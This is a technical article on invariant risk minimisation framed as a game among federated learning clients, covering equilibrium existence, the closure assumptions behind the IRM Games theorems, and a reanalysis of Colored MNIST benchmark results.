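# Invariant risk minimisation as a game among federated clients, and when best responses reach an equilibrium

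## Background: federated clients, misleading correlations and invariant prediction

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the parties who collected it. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) trains a model on data from several sources so that it ignores patterns peculiar to some of them. The two ideas arose separately, in 2016 and 2019. In 2020 researchers recast IRM as a game in which each data source controls part of a shared predictor, and a federated version in 2022 made the clients the players. The game is at equilibrium when no source can do better by changing only its own part of the predictor.

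### Training without moving the data

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term "federated learning". Each client keeps its own data and exchanges only model updates with a central server. The paper's intended clients were mobile phones. Suppose client k holds n_k of the n training examples, and let its risk R_k(θ) be the average loss of a model with parameters θ on its data. The aim is to minimise the weighted average Σ_k (n_k/n) R_k(θ). Pooled training, which the papers call empirical risk minimisation, minimises the same quantity with all the data gathered in one place.

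The simplest algorithm is FedSGD. At the start of a round the server sends the current parameters θ_t to the clients. Client k computes the gradient g_k of its own risk at θ_t and sends it back. The server then takes one step with learning rate η:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η Σ_k (n_k/n) g_k

The weighted sum of the clients' gradients is the gradient of the pooled risk, so when every client takes part, a round of FedSGD is one step of ordinary gradient descent. The drawback is that FedSGD needs many rounds. Phones have slow and intermittent connections, while computation on the device takes very little time, so it is better to do more work between messages.

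In FedAvg, client k starts from θ_t, takes many gradient steps on small batches of its own data, and returns its final parameters, θ^k_{t+1}. The server averages these as θ_{t+1} = Σ_k (n_k/n) θ^k_{t+1}. If each client takes a single step on its full data, FedAvg and FedSGD coincide. With more steps they differ, because each client computes its later gradients at parameters that the others do not share.

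How much this matters depends on how far the clients' data differ. McMahan and colleagues divided MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, among 100 clients and counted the rounds a convolutional network needed to reach 99% accuracy. With shuffled data, FedSGD took 626 rounds and the best FedAvg setting took 18, a 34.8-fold speed-up. When they sorted the images by digit, so that most clients held only two of the ten digits, FedSGD took 483 rounds and the best FedAvg setting took 173, a 2.8-fold speed-up. Another FedAvg setting needed 1,000 rounds. Uneven data do not always reduce FedAvg's advantage, however. On lines from Shakespeare's plays, with one client per speaking role, FedAvg sped up training more with the natural split than with a balanced one, perhaps because a few roles have very many lines.

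*FL Games* (Gupta, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) describes the underlying problem as drift. A client's local steps move the model towards the optimum for that client's data, which can be far from the optimum for all clients' combined data.

### Spurious features

Drift slows training or makes it unstable. Even if training reaches the minimum of the pooled risk, the model can still rely on misleading correlations. Gupta and colleagues give the example of hospitals that collect mammograms for detecting breast cancer. The hospitals differ in imaging equipment, patients and prevalence of the disease, and any of these differences can produce a correlation with the diagnosis that holds at one hospital but not at another. By contrast, the features that reveal microcalcifications, tiny deposits of calcium in the breast, predict cancer in the same way everywhere.

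In this literature, an environment is one data-generating distribution, and here each client holds one environment. A spurious feature is one whose relation to the label changes between environments. *Linear Regression Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and Dhurandhar, 2020) cites work by DeGrave and colleagues in which models that detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays relied on signs of where an image came from rather than on the state of the lungs.

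Most experiments on the subject use Colored MNIST, an artificial dataset that Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) built in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. Each digit image gets a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, which is flipped with probability 0.25 to give the final label. The final label is then copied into a colour code, which is flipped with a probability that depends on the environment (0.2 and 0.1 in the two training environments, 0.9 in the test environment). The digit is painted red for code 1 and green for code 0. The label therefore agrees with shape equally often in every environment, but with colour at a different rate in each.

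| Environment | Label agrees with digit shape | Label agrees with colour |
|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 75% | 80% |
| Training 2 | 75% | 90% |
| Test | 75% | 10% |

A rule that uses only colour is right 85% of the time across the two training environments but 10% of the time in the test environment, while a rule that uses only shape is right 75% of the time in both training and test. Pooled training therefore favours colour. In the experiment by Arjovsky and colleagues, it gave 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. Training fails in the same way when the data stay on the clients. Gupta and colleagues report test accuracies of 10.45% for FedSGD and 12.52% for FedAvg. More rounds or better averaging would not help, because using colour lowers the pooled risk.

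The difference between 80% and 90% across the two training sets shows that colour is an unreliable predictor. Machine-learning practitioners usually shuffle the sets together, which destroys this evidence, but in federated learning the data come already divided by source.

### Invariance and the two-level problem

The idea of using differences between environments in this way comes from causal inference. As long as nobody intervenes on the label, its distribution given its direct causes stays the same in every environment. In 2016 Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen used this fact to develop invariant causal prediction. The method fits a regression on each subset of the variables in every environment and searches for a subset whose prediction errors have the same distribution in all of them. Arjovsky and colleagues object that the method covers only linear models, that the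 search grows exponentially with the number of variables, and that it assumes variables that could sensibly be causes, which single pixels are not.

They illustrate the matter with a small example. A variable X₁ causes the label Y, and Y in turn causes X₂:

Y = X₁ + noise, X₂ = Y + noise of variance 1

Both X₁ and the noise in Y have variance σ², which is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The least-squares regression of Y on X₁ alone has coefficient 1 in both environments. Regressing on both variables gives coefficients 1/(σ² + 1) on X₁ and σ²/(σ² + 1) on X₂, or roughly 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. X₂ predicts Y better than X₁ does in both environments, but its coefficient changes between them. In a new environment where X₂ is fixed at an extreme value, such as a million, a predictor that uses it can have arbitrarily large error, while the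 rule that predicts Y to be X₁ works as before. Invariant causal prediction would miss this rule because it requires the errors to have the same distribution in every environment, and the variance of the noise in Y differs.

IRM asks for less: only the best predictor has to be the same everywhere. Let Φ be the representation, a map that turns raw inputs into features, and let w be a predictor that acts on those features, so that w∘Φ means "apply Φ, then w". The IRM problem is

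minimise Σ_k R_k(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,
subject to: w minimises R_k(v∘Φ) over all predictors v, for every environment k.

A pair (Φ, w) that meets the constraint is an invariant predictor, meaning that w is optimal in every training environment given the shared representation Φ. In the example, a Φ that keeps X₁ and drops X₂ meets the constraint with w = 1, but no w meets it if Φ keeps both variables. On Colored MNIST, a representation that keeps only colour also fails, because the correct confidence in a label predicted from colour is 80% in one environment and 90% in the other.

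### The penalty and its price

The problem has two levels. The outer minimisation ranges over Φ and w, but to check any candidate Φ one has to solve another minimisation for each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues judged this too hard to do directly and put a penalty in place of the constraint. Their practical version, IRMv1, is

minimise Σ_k [ R_k(Φ) + λ · (derivative of R_k(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ] over Φ.

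Φ now outputs the prediction, and w is a single number that multiplies it. If the loss is convex and the derivative is zero in an environment, rescaling the prediction cannot lower the risk there. The weight λ sets the trade-off between low risk and invariance.

The penalty uses a derivative because a more obvious measure, the distance between w and the best predictor for each environment, failed. That distance jumps at the solution one wants. As Φ's weight on X₂ shrinks towards zero, the coefficient in each environment's best predictor grows to compensate, and the compensation stops only when the weight is exactly zero. The derivative has no such jump. The value of w is fixed at 1 because otherwise one could shrink Φ, enlarge w to match, and drive the penalty to zero without changing any prediction.

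The method worked on Colored MNIST, reaching 66.9% accuracy in the test environment, compared with 17.1% for pooled training and 73.0% for a model given only grey images. It has three kinds of drawbacks.

The penalty is much weaker than the original constraint. It covers only linear changes to the prediction, and a Φ that always outputs zero satisfies it, even where another constant would predict better. The risk term should rule out that case, but Arjovsky and colleagues left open whether the two terms together rule out all other non-invariant predictors.

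It is also non-convex, even for linear models, so the result can depend on where training starts. The example above is small enough to show why. For the predictor v₁X₁ + v₂X₂, half the derivative in the penalty works out as

σ²(v₁² + 2v₁v₂ + 2v₂² − v₁ − 2v₂) + v₂².

This expression is zero at both σ² = 10 and σ² = 20 only if the bracket and v₂² are both zero, so v₂ = 0 and v₁ is either 1 or 0. The penalty therefore has two separate minima, the invariant predictor (v₁ = 1) and the useless predictor that always outputs zero (v₁ = 0), and is higher between them.

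The penalty weight λ must also be chosen, and if it is too small, the spurious rule still has a lower total loss than the invariant rule. The spurious rule "predict X₂" has a squared error of 1 and a penalty of 4 in each of the two environments, so at λ = 1 its total is 2 + 8 = 10. The invariant rule "predict X₁" has squared errors of 10 and 20 and no penalty, so its total is 30.

Many researchers have since proposed other approximations to the two-level problem. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (Yoshida and Naganuma, 2024) reports that none of them generally beats well-tuned pooled training. IRM therefore matters here mainly because the games began from it.

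### Games, equilibria and orders of play

Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, dispensed with the penalty by making each environment a player in a game over a shared predictor. A game, in the mathematical sense, consists of a set of players, a set of possible choices for each, and for each player a utility: a number that depends on everybody's choices. A player's best response is a choice that maximises its utility given what the others have chosen. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own. In symbols, s* is an equilibrium if

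u_i(s*_i, s*_{−i}) ≥ u_i(s_i, s*_{−i}) for every player i and every choice s_i open to it,

where s_{−i} stands for the choices of everyone except i. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, called such a combination "self-countering": each part of it is a best response to the rest.

Best-response dynamics are the natural way to look for an equilibrium. Each player keeps switching to its best choice given the others' latest choices. Players can move one at a time in a fixed order (turn-taking) or all in the same round (simultaneous play). The 2020 games used turn-taking. Gupta and colleagues wanted simultaneous play for federated learning, because under turn-taking the last client has to wait for all the others.

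Whether players take turns or move simultaneously can decide whether they reach an equilibrium. In a simple example, player A chooses a number a and player B a number b, both between 0 and 10. Each player's loss is (a − b)², and their utility is minus that loss, so every pair with a = b is an equilibrium. Suppose play starts at a = 2 and b = 8. If they take turns and A goes first, A moves to 8, B has no reason to move, and play ends at (8, 8). If they move simultaneously, A moves to 8 while B moves to 2, and they keep swapping numbers forever, each losing 36 in every round.

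If only B's loss changes, to (a + b − 10)², A's best response is still a = b, but B's becomes b = 10 − a, and the only equilibrium is (5, 5). From the same starting point, turn-taking goes through (8, 8), (8, 2) and (2, 2), then returns to (2, 8). Simultaneous play follows the same loop, so neither order reaches the equilibrium.

In 1952 the economist Gérard Debreu proved a theorem that gives conditions under which a Nash equilibrium exists. Dasgupta and Maskin state the conditions in full generality in *Debreu’s social equilibrium existence theorem*; the work on IRM uses a special case, the concave game. A game is concave if every player's set of choices is compact (closed and bounded) and convex (containing every point between any two of its members), and if every player's utility is continuous in all the players' choices and concave in the player's own. Every concave game has a Nash equilibrium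 in which no player randomises.

The proof uses the map from each combination of choices to the set of best responses to it. Concavity makes each of these sets convex, and continuity rules out jumps in the map. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees a combination that belongs to its own set of best responses. The proof gives no procedure for reaching that combination. Both versions of the game between A and B are concave, even where best responses cycle.

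The boundedness condition is easy to overlook, but without it an equilibrium may not exist. Suppose A wants to be exactly one above B, with loss (a − b − 1)², and B wants to be exactly one above A, with loss (b − a − 1)². If they can choose any real number, there is no equilibrium, because at least one of them would always prefer a higher number. If both are restricted to the range from 0 to 10, (10, 10) is an equilibrium, where each has a loss of 1 and could reduce it only by going above 10.

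## 2020: the ensemble game and its link to invariant predictors

Ahuja and colleagues published the conference version of their game in July 2020. Their main theorem is that the game's equilibria are exactly the invariant predictors, for any finite number of environments and for both linear and nonlinear predictors. The theorem does not guarantee that an equilibrium exists, which depends mostly on the representation.

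### The rules of the game

Before play starts, someone picks a representation Φ, and all the clients observe it. Each of the m clients then chooses a predictor w_k from a common class H of functions that act on the output of Φ. The ensemble predictor is the average

w̄ = (w_1 + … + w_m)/m,

and every client has to use it. Client k's utility is minus its own risk, −R_k(w̄∘Φ). The other clients' data never enter that utility. The other clients affect client k only through the predictors they contribute to the average.

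In classification, the ensemble averages the clients' scores. With two clients and two classes, the ensemble's score for each class is the mean of the two clients' scores for that class, and a softmax then turns these means into probabilities. FedAvg averages parameters instead. The two operations agree for linear predictors but not for neural networks, where the ensemble consists of m separate networks.

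For a fixed Φ, this is an ordinary game with ordinary Nash equilibria. The full problem adds an outer choice of Φ:

minimise Σ_k R_k(w̄∘Φ) over Φ and w_1, …, w_m,
subject to: for every client k, v = w_k minimises R_k([(v + Σ_{q≠k} w_q)/m]∘Φ) over all v in H.

The constraint is the definition of an equilibrium, written in terms of risk. IRM requires the same w for every environment, but in the game each client chooses freely from H, and averaging gives them all the same predictor. Yoshida and Naganuma also note that H can contain nonlinear functions here, whereas the IRMv1 penalty checks only linear changes to the prediction.

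The example from the previous section, in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, shows what an equilibrium looks like. Let Φ keep only X₁, and let the two clients choose numbers a₁ and a₂, so that the ensemble predicts āX₁ with ā = (a₁ + a₂)/2. A client whose noise variance is σ² then has risk

σ²(1 − ā)² + σ²,

which is lowest at ā = 1 whether σ² is 10 or 20. Every pair with a₁ + a₂ = 2 is therefore an equilibrium. One such pair is (1, 1). Another is (5, −3), in which neither client's own predictor is any good, but this costs them nothing because only the average makes predictions.

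In the follow-up paper *Linear Regression Games*, Ahuja and colleagues sum the clients' predictors instead of averaging them. This changes only the scale if the clients can choose any weights. But if every weight must lie between −B and B, the sum of two weights can reach 2B, while their average cannot exceed B.

### Why equilibria and invariant predictors coincide

Theorem 1 needs one assumption, which Ahuja and colleagues call affine closure. It means that the sum of any two predictors in H is also in H, as is any multiple of either. Under this assumption, the choices (w_1, …, w_m) are an equilibrium for a given Φ exactly when their average w̄ is an invariant predictor on top of Φ. The proof of each direction is by contradiction.

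Start with an invariant predictor. Suppose w̄ is optimal for every client given Φ, but client k could lower its risk by switching from w_k to some v. The ensemble would become

w′ = (v + Σ_{q≠k} w_q)/m.

By affine closure, w′ is in H. It has a lower risk for client k than w̄ does, so w̄ was not optimal for client k after all.

Now start with an equilibrium. Suppose that H contains some w′ with a lower risk for client k than w̄ has. Client k can then play

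v = m·w′ − Σ_{q≠k} w_q,

which affine closure also places in H. With this choice the others' contributions cancel and the ensemble is exactly w′. Client k has gained by changing only its own predictor, so the original choices were not an equilibrium.

When a client moves, it can cancel the others' choices and set the ensemble to any predictor in H. For example, if three clients choose numbers, two of them play 4 and 7, and the third wants the average to be 2, it plays −5. At an equilibrium, the ensemble w̄ must therefore be a client optimum for every client at once, where a client optimum is the predictor that a client would choose if it controlled the whole ensemble.

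In the ensemble game with affine closure, every client at equilibrium has the lowest risk that H permits on top of Φ. This is unusual, because in most games an equilibrium can leave every player dissatisfied, as it did when two players each wanted to be one above the other and both ended up at 10. But if no single predictor is best for every client, the ensemble game has no equilibrium. Pooled training would give these clients a compromise, whereas in the game at least one of them could always lower its own risk by changing its predictor.

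The proof doesn't require a convex loss or predictors of any particular form, so it covers nonlinear classes. Its two directions need different closure properties of H. The proof that invariance implies equilibrium introduces only one new function, an average of members of H, so it is enough for H to be convex. In the other direction, the client has to overshoot, as the player that chose −5 did, and a bounded class may not contain the predictor it needs.

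A further theorem in the conference version draws a consequence for unseen environments. Since the two sets of predictors are equal, any guarantee for invariant predictors carries over to equilibria. Ahuja and colleagues carry over the main guarantee that Arjovsky and colleagues had proved, for linear predictors and linear representations. It requires more than n − r + n/r sufficiently diverse training environments, where n is the number of features and r the rank of Φ. With ten features and a rank of five, that means at least eight environments. (The extra theorem shifts the numbering: Theorems 2 and 3 of the preprint are Theorems 3 and 4 of the conference version. The preprint's numbers are the ones used below.)

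### Which predictors satisfy the assumption

Linear predictors, kernel methods and the L^p spaces (functions whose p-th power has a finite integral) all satisfy affine closure. So do weighted sums of simple "weak learners", as in boosting, if the number of learners is unlimited. If each predictor can use at most k learners, affine closure fails because the sum of two predictors may need 2k.

Neural networks matter most in practice, and Ahuja and colleagues include ReLU networks of arbitrary depth, whose units output max(0, x), in their list. In the appendix they weaken this to an approximate claim. ReLU networks can approximate any integrable function arbitrarily closely, and each half of the proof relies on a strict improvement in some client's risk. If the loss is Lipschitz, so that it changes at most L times as fast as the score, then replacing a function f with a network f̂ changes the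 risk by at most L times the average distance between f and f̂. A close enough network therefore keeps some of the improvement, so the contradiction still holds. Two-class cross-entropy meets the Lipschitz condition with L = 1, but squared error does not meet it if scores are unbounded.

The appendix makes a weaker claim than necessary for networks of unlimited size. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (2016) proves that ReLU networks can represent every continuous piecewise linear function exactly. Sums and multiples of such functions are also continuous and piecewise linear, so the class is exactly closed under both operations.

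In practice, though, people fix the number of layers and units before training, and closure then fails. For example, one network with a single hidden unit can compute max(0, x) and another max(0, x − 1), but their average has three linear pieces, with slopes 0, ½ and 1. A network with one hidden layer needs at least p − 1 units to produce p pieces, so the average needs two units and lies outside the class of single-unit networks.

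Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2018) proved in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* that the functions computed by a fixed architecture do not form a convex set for any activation function in common use. For ReLU and sigmoid units, the set stays non-convex even after adding every function within a fixed distance of it, however large. Neither half of Theorem 1 is therefore guaranteed for these networks, since even the easier half requires averages to stay in the class.

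In their experiments, Ahuja and colleagues gave each client a network with two hidden layers of 390 units. To make the ensemble equal a predictor w′ when the opponent plays w₂, client 1 would have to compute 2w′ − w₂, which generally takes a network large enough to contain both. At an equilibrium between such clients, neither can improve the ensemble by changing its own network, but the ensemble is not necessarily the best predictor for either of them. Larger networks can approximate 2w′ − w₂ more closely, but the appendix gives no bound on the size required.

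### Equilibria with bounded weights

Theorem 1 equates two sets, but both may be empty. Theorem 3 of the preprint shows that, under certain conditions, the game has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. It assumes that the predictors are linear, that their weights lie in a closed, bounded and convex set with a non-empty interior, and that the loss is convex and continuous in the weights, as squared error and cross-entropy are. The standard case is the bounded game, in which each weight must lie between −B and B. The theorem assumes nothing about how the data arose, and Φ may be nonlinear.

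Ahuja and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists by checking Debreu's conditions for a concave game. The set of choices is compact and convex by assumption. The ensemble's weights are an average of the clients' weights, which is a linear operation, and a convex function of a linear function is convex. Taking the expectation over the data preserves convexity. Client k's risk is therefore convex in its own weights, so its utility is concave.

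The equilibrium's properties depend on where it lies in the permitted set. If every client's weights are in the interior, each client's choice is a local minimum of a convex function, and therefore a global minimum. No client would then change its weights even if the bounds were removed, so the choices are also an equilibrium among all linear predictors. The set of all linear predictors does satisfy affine closure, so the ensemble is invariant by Theorem 1.

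This argument fails on the boundary, where invariance can fail too. In the running example, let Φ keep only X₂. The best coefficient on X₂ is 20/21 ≈ 0.952 for client 1 and 40/41 ≈ 0.976 for client 2. Without bounds, each client would keep correcting the other. With B = 2, client 2 raises its weight to the limit of 2, client 1 settles at about −0.095, and the average is 0.952. This is the only equilibrium, and its predictor relies entirely on the spurious feature. Bounds make it easy to guarantee that an equilibrium exists, but Theorem 3 alone does not rule out reliance on spurious features.

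An ensemble can still be good when a client is on the boundary. If Φ keeps only X₁, the pair (2, 0) puts client 1 on the boundary, but the ensemble is still the invariant rule "predict X₁". Ahuja and colleagues left open which conditions lead to equilibria in the interior or on the boundary, and their follow-up paper partly answers this for linear regression.

Theorem 3 does not extend to neural networks, whether a client chooses a function or the network's weights. Petersen and colleagues showed that the set of functions the client can choose from is not convex. If the client instead chooses weights from a bounded box, the set of choices is convex, but the risk is not in general a convex function of the weights.

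Even without concavity, the game can still have a mixed equilibrium, in which each client chooses a probability distribution over predictors and draws from it. Ahuja and colleagues cite a 1952 theorem by Irving Glicksberg, which guarantees a mixed equilibrium if the sets of choices are compact and the utilities are continuous. Networks with bounded weights meet these conditions.

This existence result guarantees only a mixed equilibrium, and the argument for Theorem 1 does not carry over to that case. It relied on client k cancelling what the others had contributed, and a client cannot cancel a random draw that it has not seen. So there is no corresponding theorem that a mixed equilibrium yields an invariant predictor. Training also produces one definite network per client, and a mixed equilibrium need not contain any single combination of networks that is stable on its own.

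### What fixing the representation assumes

The outer choice of Φ takes a lot of computation because each candidate defines its own game. Ahuja and colleagues therefore studied two versions. In the variable version, V-IRM, a representation learner updates Φ between the clients' turns. In the fixed version, F-IRM, Φ is the identity, so clients predict directly from the raw inputs. Ahuja and colleagues justify the fixed version with Theorem 2.

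The theorem covers representations that are invertible, differentiable and Lipschitz, and takes H to be an L^p space. If at least one such representation has an invariant predictor with a finite L^p norm, then the invariant predictors available from all of these representations are the same as those available from the identity. By Theorem 1, they are also the equilibrium ensembles of the game played on the identity. Ahuja and colleagues conclude that one "can simply fix Φ = I" and look for equilibria there.

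The proof uses the fact that if Φ is invertible, any function v of the raw input x can be written as (v∘Φ⁻¹)∘Φ, so anything that can be predicted from x can also be predicted from Φ(x). If some v had a lower risk for client k than w∘Φ, then replacing w with v∘Φ⁻¹ would give that same lower risk, and w would not be optimal for client k given Φ. The proof also requires v∘Φ⁻¹ to belong to the L^p space, which follows from a bound on how much a Lipschitz map can stretch volumes.

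Theorem 2 compares the identity only with invertible representations, which are equivalent to it because they discard no information. The theorem therefore does not cover the map that keeps X₁ and drops X₂, which has no inverse.

The assumption that an invariant predictor exists is also stronger than it looks. For an invertible Φ, it means that one predictor is optimal for every client when all of them use all the features. This predictor also minimises the pooled risk, because the pooled risk is a weighted average of the clients' risks and the predictor minimises each of them. When such a predictor exists, any other predictor that minimises the pooled risk must also minimise every client's risk. So wherever Theorem 2 applies, pooled training and the game on the identity have the same solutions. This is an inference from the theorems, and Ahuja and colleagues do not state it in the paper.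 Their *Linear Regression Games* makes a similar point about the linear case, that pooled training, IRM and the game should all do well when the clients' least-squares solutions agree.

When the best predictions from all the features differ between clients, Theorem 1 implies that both sets are empty: there is no invariant predictor on the identity and no equilibrium either. (For linear regression, the follow-up paper proves the absence of an equilibrium directly.) Colored MNIST is such a case. Take an image whose shape points to label 1 and whose colour points to label 0, and suppose that a predictor can read both perfectly. In the first training environment the probability of label 1 is

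(0.75 × 0.2)/(0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8) ≈ 43%.

In the second environment colour is more reliable, and the same calculation with 0.1 and 0.9 gives 25%. Cross-entropy is minimised by predicting the correct probability, so the two clients have different optima and the unrestricted game on the identity has no equilibrium. F-IRM's results on this dataset therefore cannot come from reaching one. The clients' optima differ only in confidence, since label 0 is the better guess in both environments. Under a loss that only counted errors, following the colour would be optimal for both clients and would qualify as invariant.

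Clients that disagree can still have an equilibrium on the identity representation if their inputs do not overlap. Arjovsky and colleagues note that, for the usual losses, invariance requires the average label to match only at values of Φ(x) that occur in both environments. Suppose that two hospitals' scanners leave different marks on every image, so that no input could come from both. A flexible predictor can then identify the hospital from the image and apply that hospital's own best rule, including any spurious features the rule uses. This predictor is optimal for both clients, so it is an invariant predictor by the definition and an equilibrium by Theorem 1. Pooled training would also find it. This situation is plausible for federated clients with different equipment, and a representation that keeps the whole input does not prevent it.

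### A missing term in the causal argument

The preprint's appendix contains a more ambitious claim for the identity. Suppose the label is a function g of its direct causes plus noise ε, where ε has mean zero and is independent of those causes. Ahuja and colleagues argue that the game on the identity then recovers g even when other features are present. For any candidate predictor h, they expand the squared error as

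E[(Y − h)²] = E[(g − h)²] + E[ε²] + 2E[(g − h)ε].

They then drop the last term and conclude that no predictor can have an error below E[ε²], which is the error of g.

The last term is zero if ε is unrelated to all the features that h uses. Independence from the causes is not enough if h also uses an effect of the label, because that effect carries information about the noise. In the running example with σ² = 10, let h be client 1's least-squares predictor from X₁ and X₂. The three terms are then about 9.09, 10 and −18.18, so the error is about 0.91, far below the supposed minimum of 10. The appendix repeats the argument, with the same gap, for causes observed only through an invertible scrambling.

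So the claim fails when the features include effects of the label, one of the main cases IRM was designed for. The identity lets through all the non-causal variables in the label's Markov blanket (the variables that together hold all the available information about the label). Ahuja and colleagues are more careful in the main text of the conference version, where they say that if Φ lets such variables through, the best predictor may differ between environments and invariance may fail.

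### What the outer objective has to do

The representation that maps every input to zero is the opposite extreme from the identity. If predictors are linear, the output is then zero whatever weights the clients choose, so every choice is a best response and every combination of choices is an equilibrium. In the linear case, there is therefore always a representation with an equilibrium, even without bounds, but the predictor this one yields is useless. As in IRM, the risk term has to rule it out. If predictors can also add a constant, even this trivial equilibrium requires the clients to have the same average label.

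With linear predictors and no bounds, the running example gives the following picture.

| Φ keeps | Client 1's optimum | Client 2's optimum | Equilibrium | Sum of risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ and X₂ | (0.09, 0.91) | (0.05, 0.95) | none | – |
| X₂ only | 0.952 | 0.976 | none | – |
| X₁ only | 1 | 1 | predicts X₁ | 30 |
| nothing | any | any | predicts 0 | 60 |

The equilibrium condition rules out representations that let X₂ through. The causal rule and the rule that always predicts zero are both equilibria, and the outer objective selects the causal rule because its total risk is 30 rather than 60. Ahuja and colleagues do not present the two roles this way, but they follow from Theorem 1 when one compares representations that discard different information. Fixing Φ to the identity removes the outer choice and leaves the clients in the first row of the table.

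Learning Φ restores the choice in principle, but a gradient method will have trouble making it. A representation of the form (X₁, cX₂) is invertible whenever c ≠ 0, so by the reasoning behind Theorem 2 the game is the same at c = 0.001 as at c = 1, and neither has an equilibrium. Equilibria appear only at c = 0, so a gradient method gets no indication from the game that a smaller c is better. The distance penalty that Arjovsky and colleagues abandoned had the same discontinuity.

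In V-IRM, Ahuja and colleagues update Φ by gradient steps that lower the sum of the clients' risks at the current ensemble, rather than by searching for that point. The outer problem minimises the same sum, but only over equilibria, and the gradient steps do not enforce this restriction. Among all predictors in the example, those with the lowest total risk rely mainly on X₂, so these steps can just as well strengthen the spurious feature as remove it.

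## 2020: the first experiments and their oscillations

Theorem 1 describes an equilibrium of the ensemble game but gives no method for reaching one. Ahuja and colleagues wrote that there were "no known techniques that are guaranteed to compute the equilibrium", whether pure or mixed. They chose best-response dynamics because the method is simple and popular. Generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fake images and another tries to detect them, are trained in a similar way, also without a known guarantee. A few months later, *Linear Regression Games* repeated that the 2020 algorithm was not guaranteed to converge. In the first experiments it did not converge, and the ensemble kept swinging between using colour and barely using it. The published scores come from runs that ended when it was barely using colour.

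### Turns of one gradient step

With two clients, the algorithm repeats this round:

1. In V-IRM, the representation learner takes one gradient step on Φ. F-IRM, which fixes Φ as the identity, skips this step.
2. Client 1 takes one gradient step on its own network to lower its own risk under the ensemble. Client 2's network stays as it is.
3. The algorithm recomputes the ensemble, and client 2 takes a step in the same way.

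A setting K determines how many rounds of updates the clients complete before Φ changes again. In the experiments, the two clients and the representation learner took turns updating.

The algorithm listings in the preprint and the conference version differ in when the ensemble is updated. In the preprint, it changes only after both clients have moved, so each would respond to the same old average, which is simultaneous play. In the conference version, it is recomputed after every step. The text of both versions describes clients taking turns, so the preprint's listing is probably a slip.

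A single gradient step is not a best response. In the unrestricted game, a best response would take the ensemble to the moving client's optimum, whereas a gradient step only moves the ensemble toward it and can fall short or overshoot.

### Four image benchmarks

Ahuja and colleagues tested both versions on Colored MNIST and on three datasets they built the same way, with the same probabilities. The task in Colored Fashion MNIST is to tell clothing from footwear, and in Colored Desprites it is to tell circles from squares. Colour is the spurious feature in both. In Structured Noise Fashion MNIST, the spurious feature is a small square of noise in the top left or bottom right corner.

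The table gives the mean and standard deviation of test accuracy, in per cent, over ten runs. Robust training minimises the larger of the two clients' risks. The last row is for pooled training on images without the spurious feature. A rule that used only the shape of the object would score 75% on every benchmark.

| Method | Colored MNIST | Colored Fashion MNIST | Colored Desprites | Structured Noise |
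|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 10.5 ± 0.7 | 22.5 ± 0.7 | 10.0 ± 0.1 | 20.1 ± 8.1 |
| Robust training | 15.2 ± 2.5 | 29.2 ± 8.6 | 10.3 ± 0.3 | 25.6 ± 9.1 |
| F-IRM | 59.9 ± 2.7 | 69.3 ± 5.8 | 48.6 ± 3.1 | 62.0 ± 2.0 |
| V-IRM | 49.1 ± 3.4 | 70.2 ± 1.5 | 50.0 ± 0.2 | 61.5 ± 0.5 |
| Penalty IRM | 62.8 ± 9.6 | 55.3 ± 12.4 | 51.8 ± 6.0 | 63.9 ± 11.0 |
| No spurious feature | 71.4 ± 0.7 | 74.7 ± 0.5 | 67.0 ± 0.7 | 74.7 ± 0.5 |

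Robust training does little better than pooled training because it optimises only for mixtures of the training environments. In any such mixture, colour agrees with the label at least 80% of the time.

The abstract claims "similar or better empirical accuracy with much lower variance" than penalty IRM. The game's accuracy was clearly better on Colored Fashion MNIST. On the other three benchmarks penalty IRM had the higher mean, but its results varied so much that ten runs can't show it is more accurate than F-IRM. On Colored MNIST, for example, it led F-IRM by 2.8 points, but the standard error of its mean was about 9.6/√10 ≈ 3 points. V-IRM did clearly worse there, at 49.1%, no better than chance. On Colored Desprites neither the game nor the penalty got more than two points above chance, although a network trained on grey images reached 67%.

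Test accuracy alone does not show whether a predictor ignores the spurious feature, but comparing it with training accuracy does. Let A be a predictor's accuracy on images where the spurious feature agrees with the label, and D its accuracy on the rest. The feature agrees on 85% of all training images and 10% of test images, so

training accuracy = 0.85A + 0.15D,
test accuracy = 0.10A + 0.90D,

and therefore A − D = (training accuracy − test accuracy)/0.75. A predictor that ignores the feature has A = D. The calculation assumes that the networks did not memorise their training images. That seems safe, because networks trained without the spurious feature lost less than one point between training and test. Applied to some of the published means, it gives the following percentages.

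| Benchmark and method | Training | Test | A (feature agrees) | D (feature disagrees) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, pooled training | 84.9 | 10.5 | 100 | 1 |
| Colored MNIST, F-IRM | 63.4 | 59.9 | 64 | 59 |
| Colored MNIST, V-IRM | 64.0 | 49.1 | 67 | 47 |
| Colored Fashion MNIST, V-IRM | 69.0 | 70.2 | 69 | 70 |
| Colored Fashion MNIST, penalty IRM | 75.0 | 55.3 | 79 | 53 |
| Structured Noise, V-IRM | 47.7 | 61.5 | 45 | 63 |

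V-IRM barely uses colour on Colored Fashion MNIST but still uses it to some extent on Colored MNIST. On Colored MNIST, F-IRM uses colour very little on average, which supports the claim by Ahuja and colleagues that it does not rely on the spurious correlation as pooled training does. It still falls 15 points short of the optimum, so it is much worse at classifying by shape than a network trained on grey images.

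On Structured Noise, by contrast, V-IRM was more accurate in the test environment than in training because it tended to predict the opposite of what the noise square's position indicated. This helped in the test environment, where the square is wrong 90% of the time. In an environment where the square agreed with the label 90% of the time, the same predictors would average about 47% accuracy.

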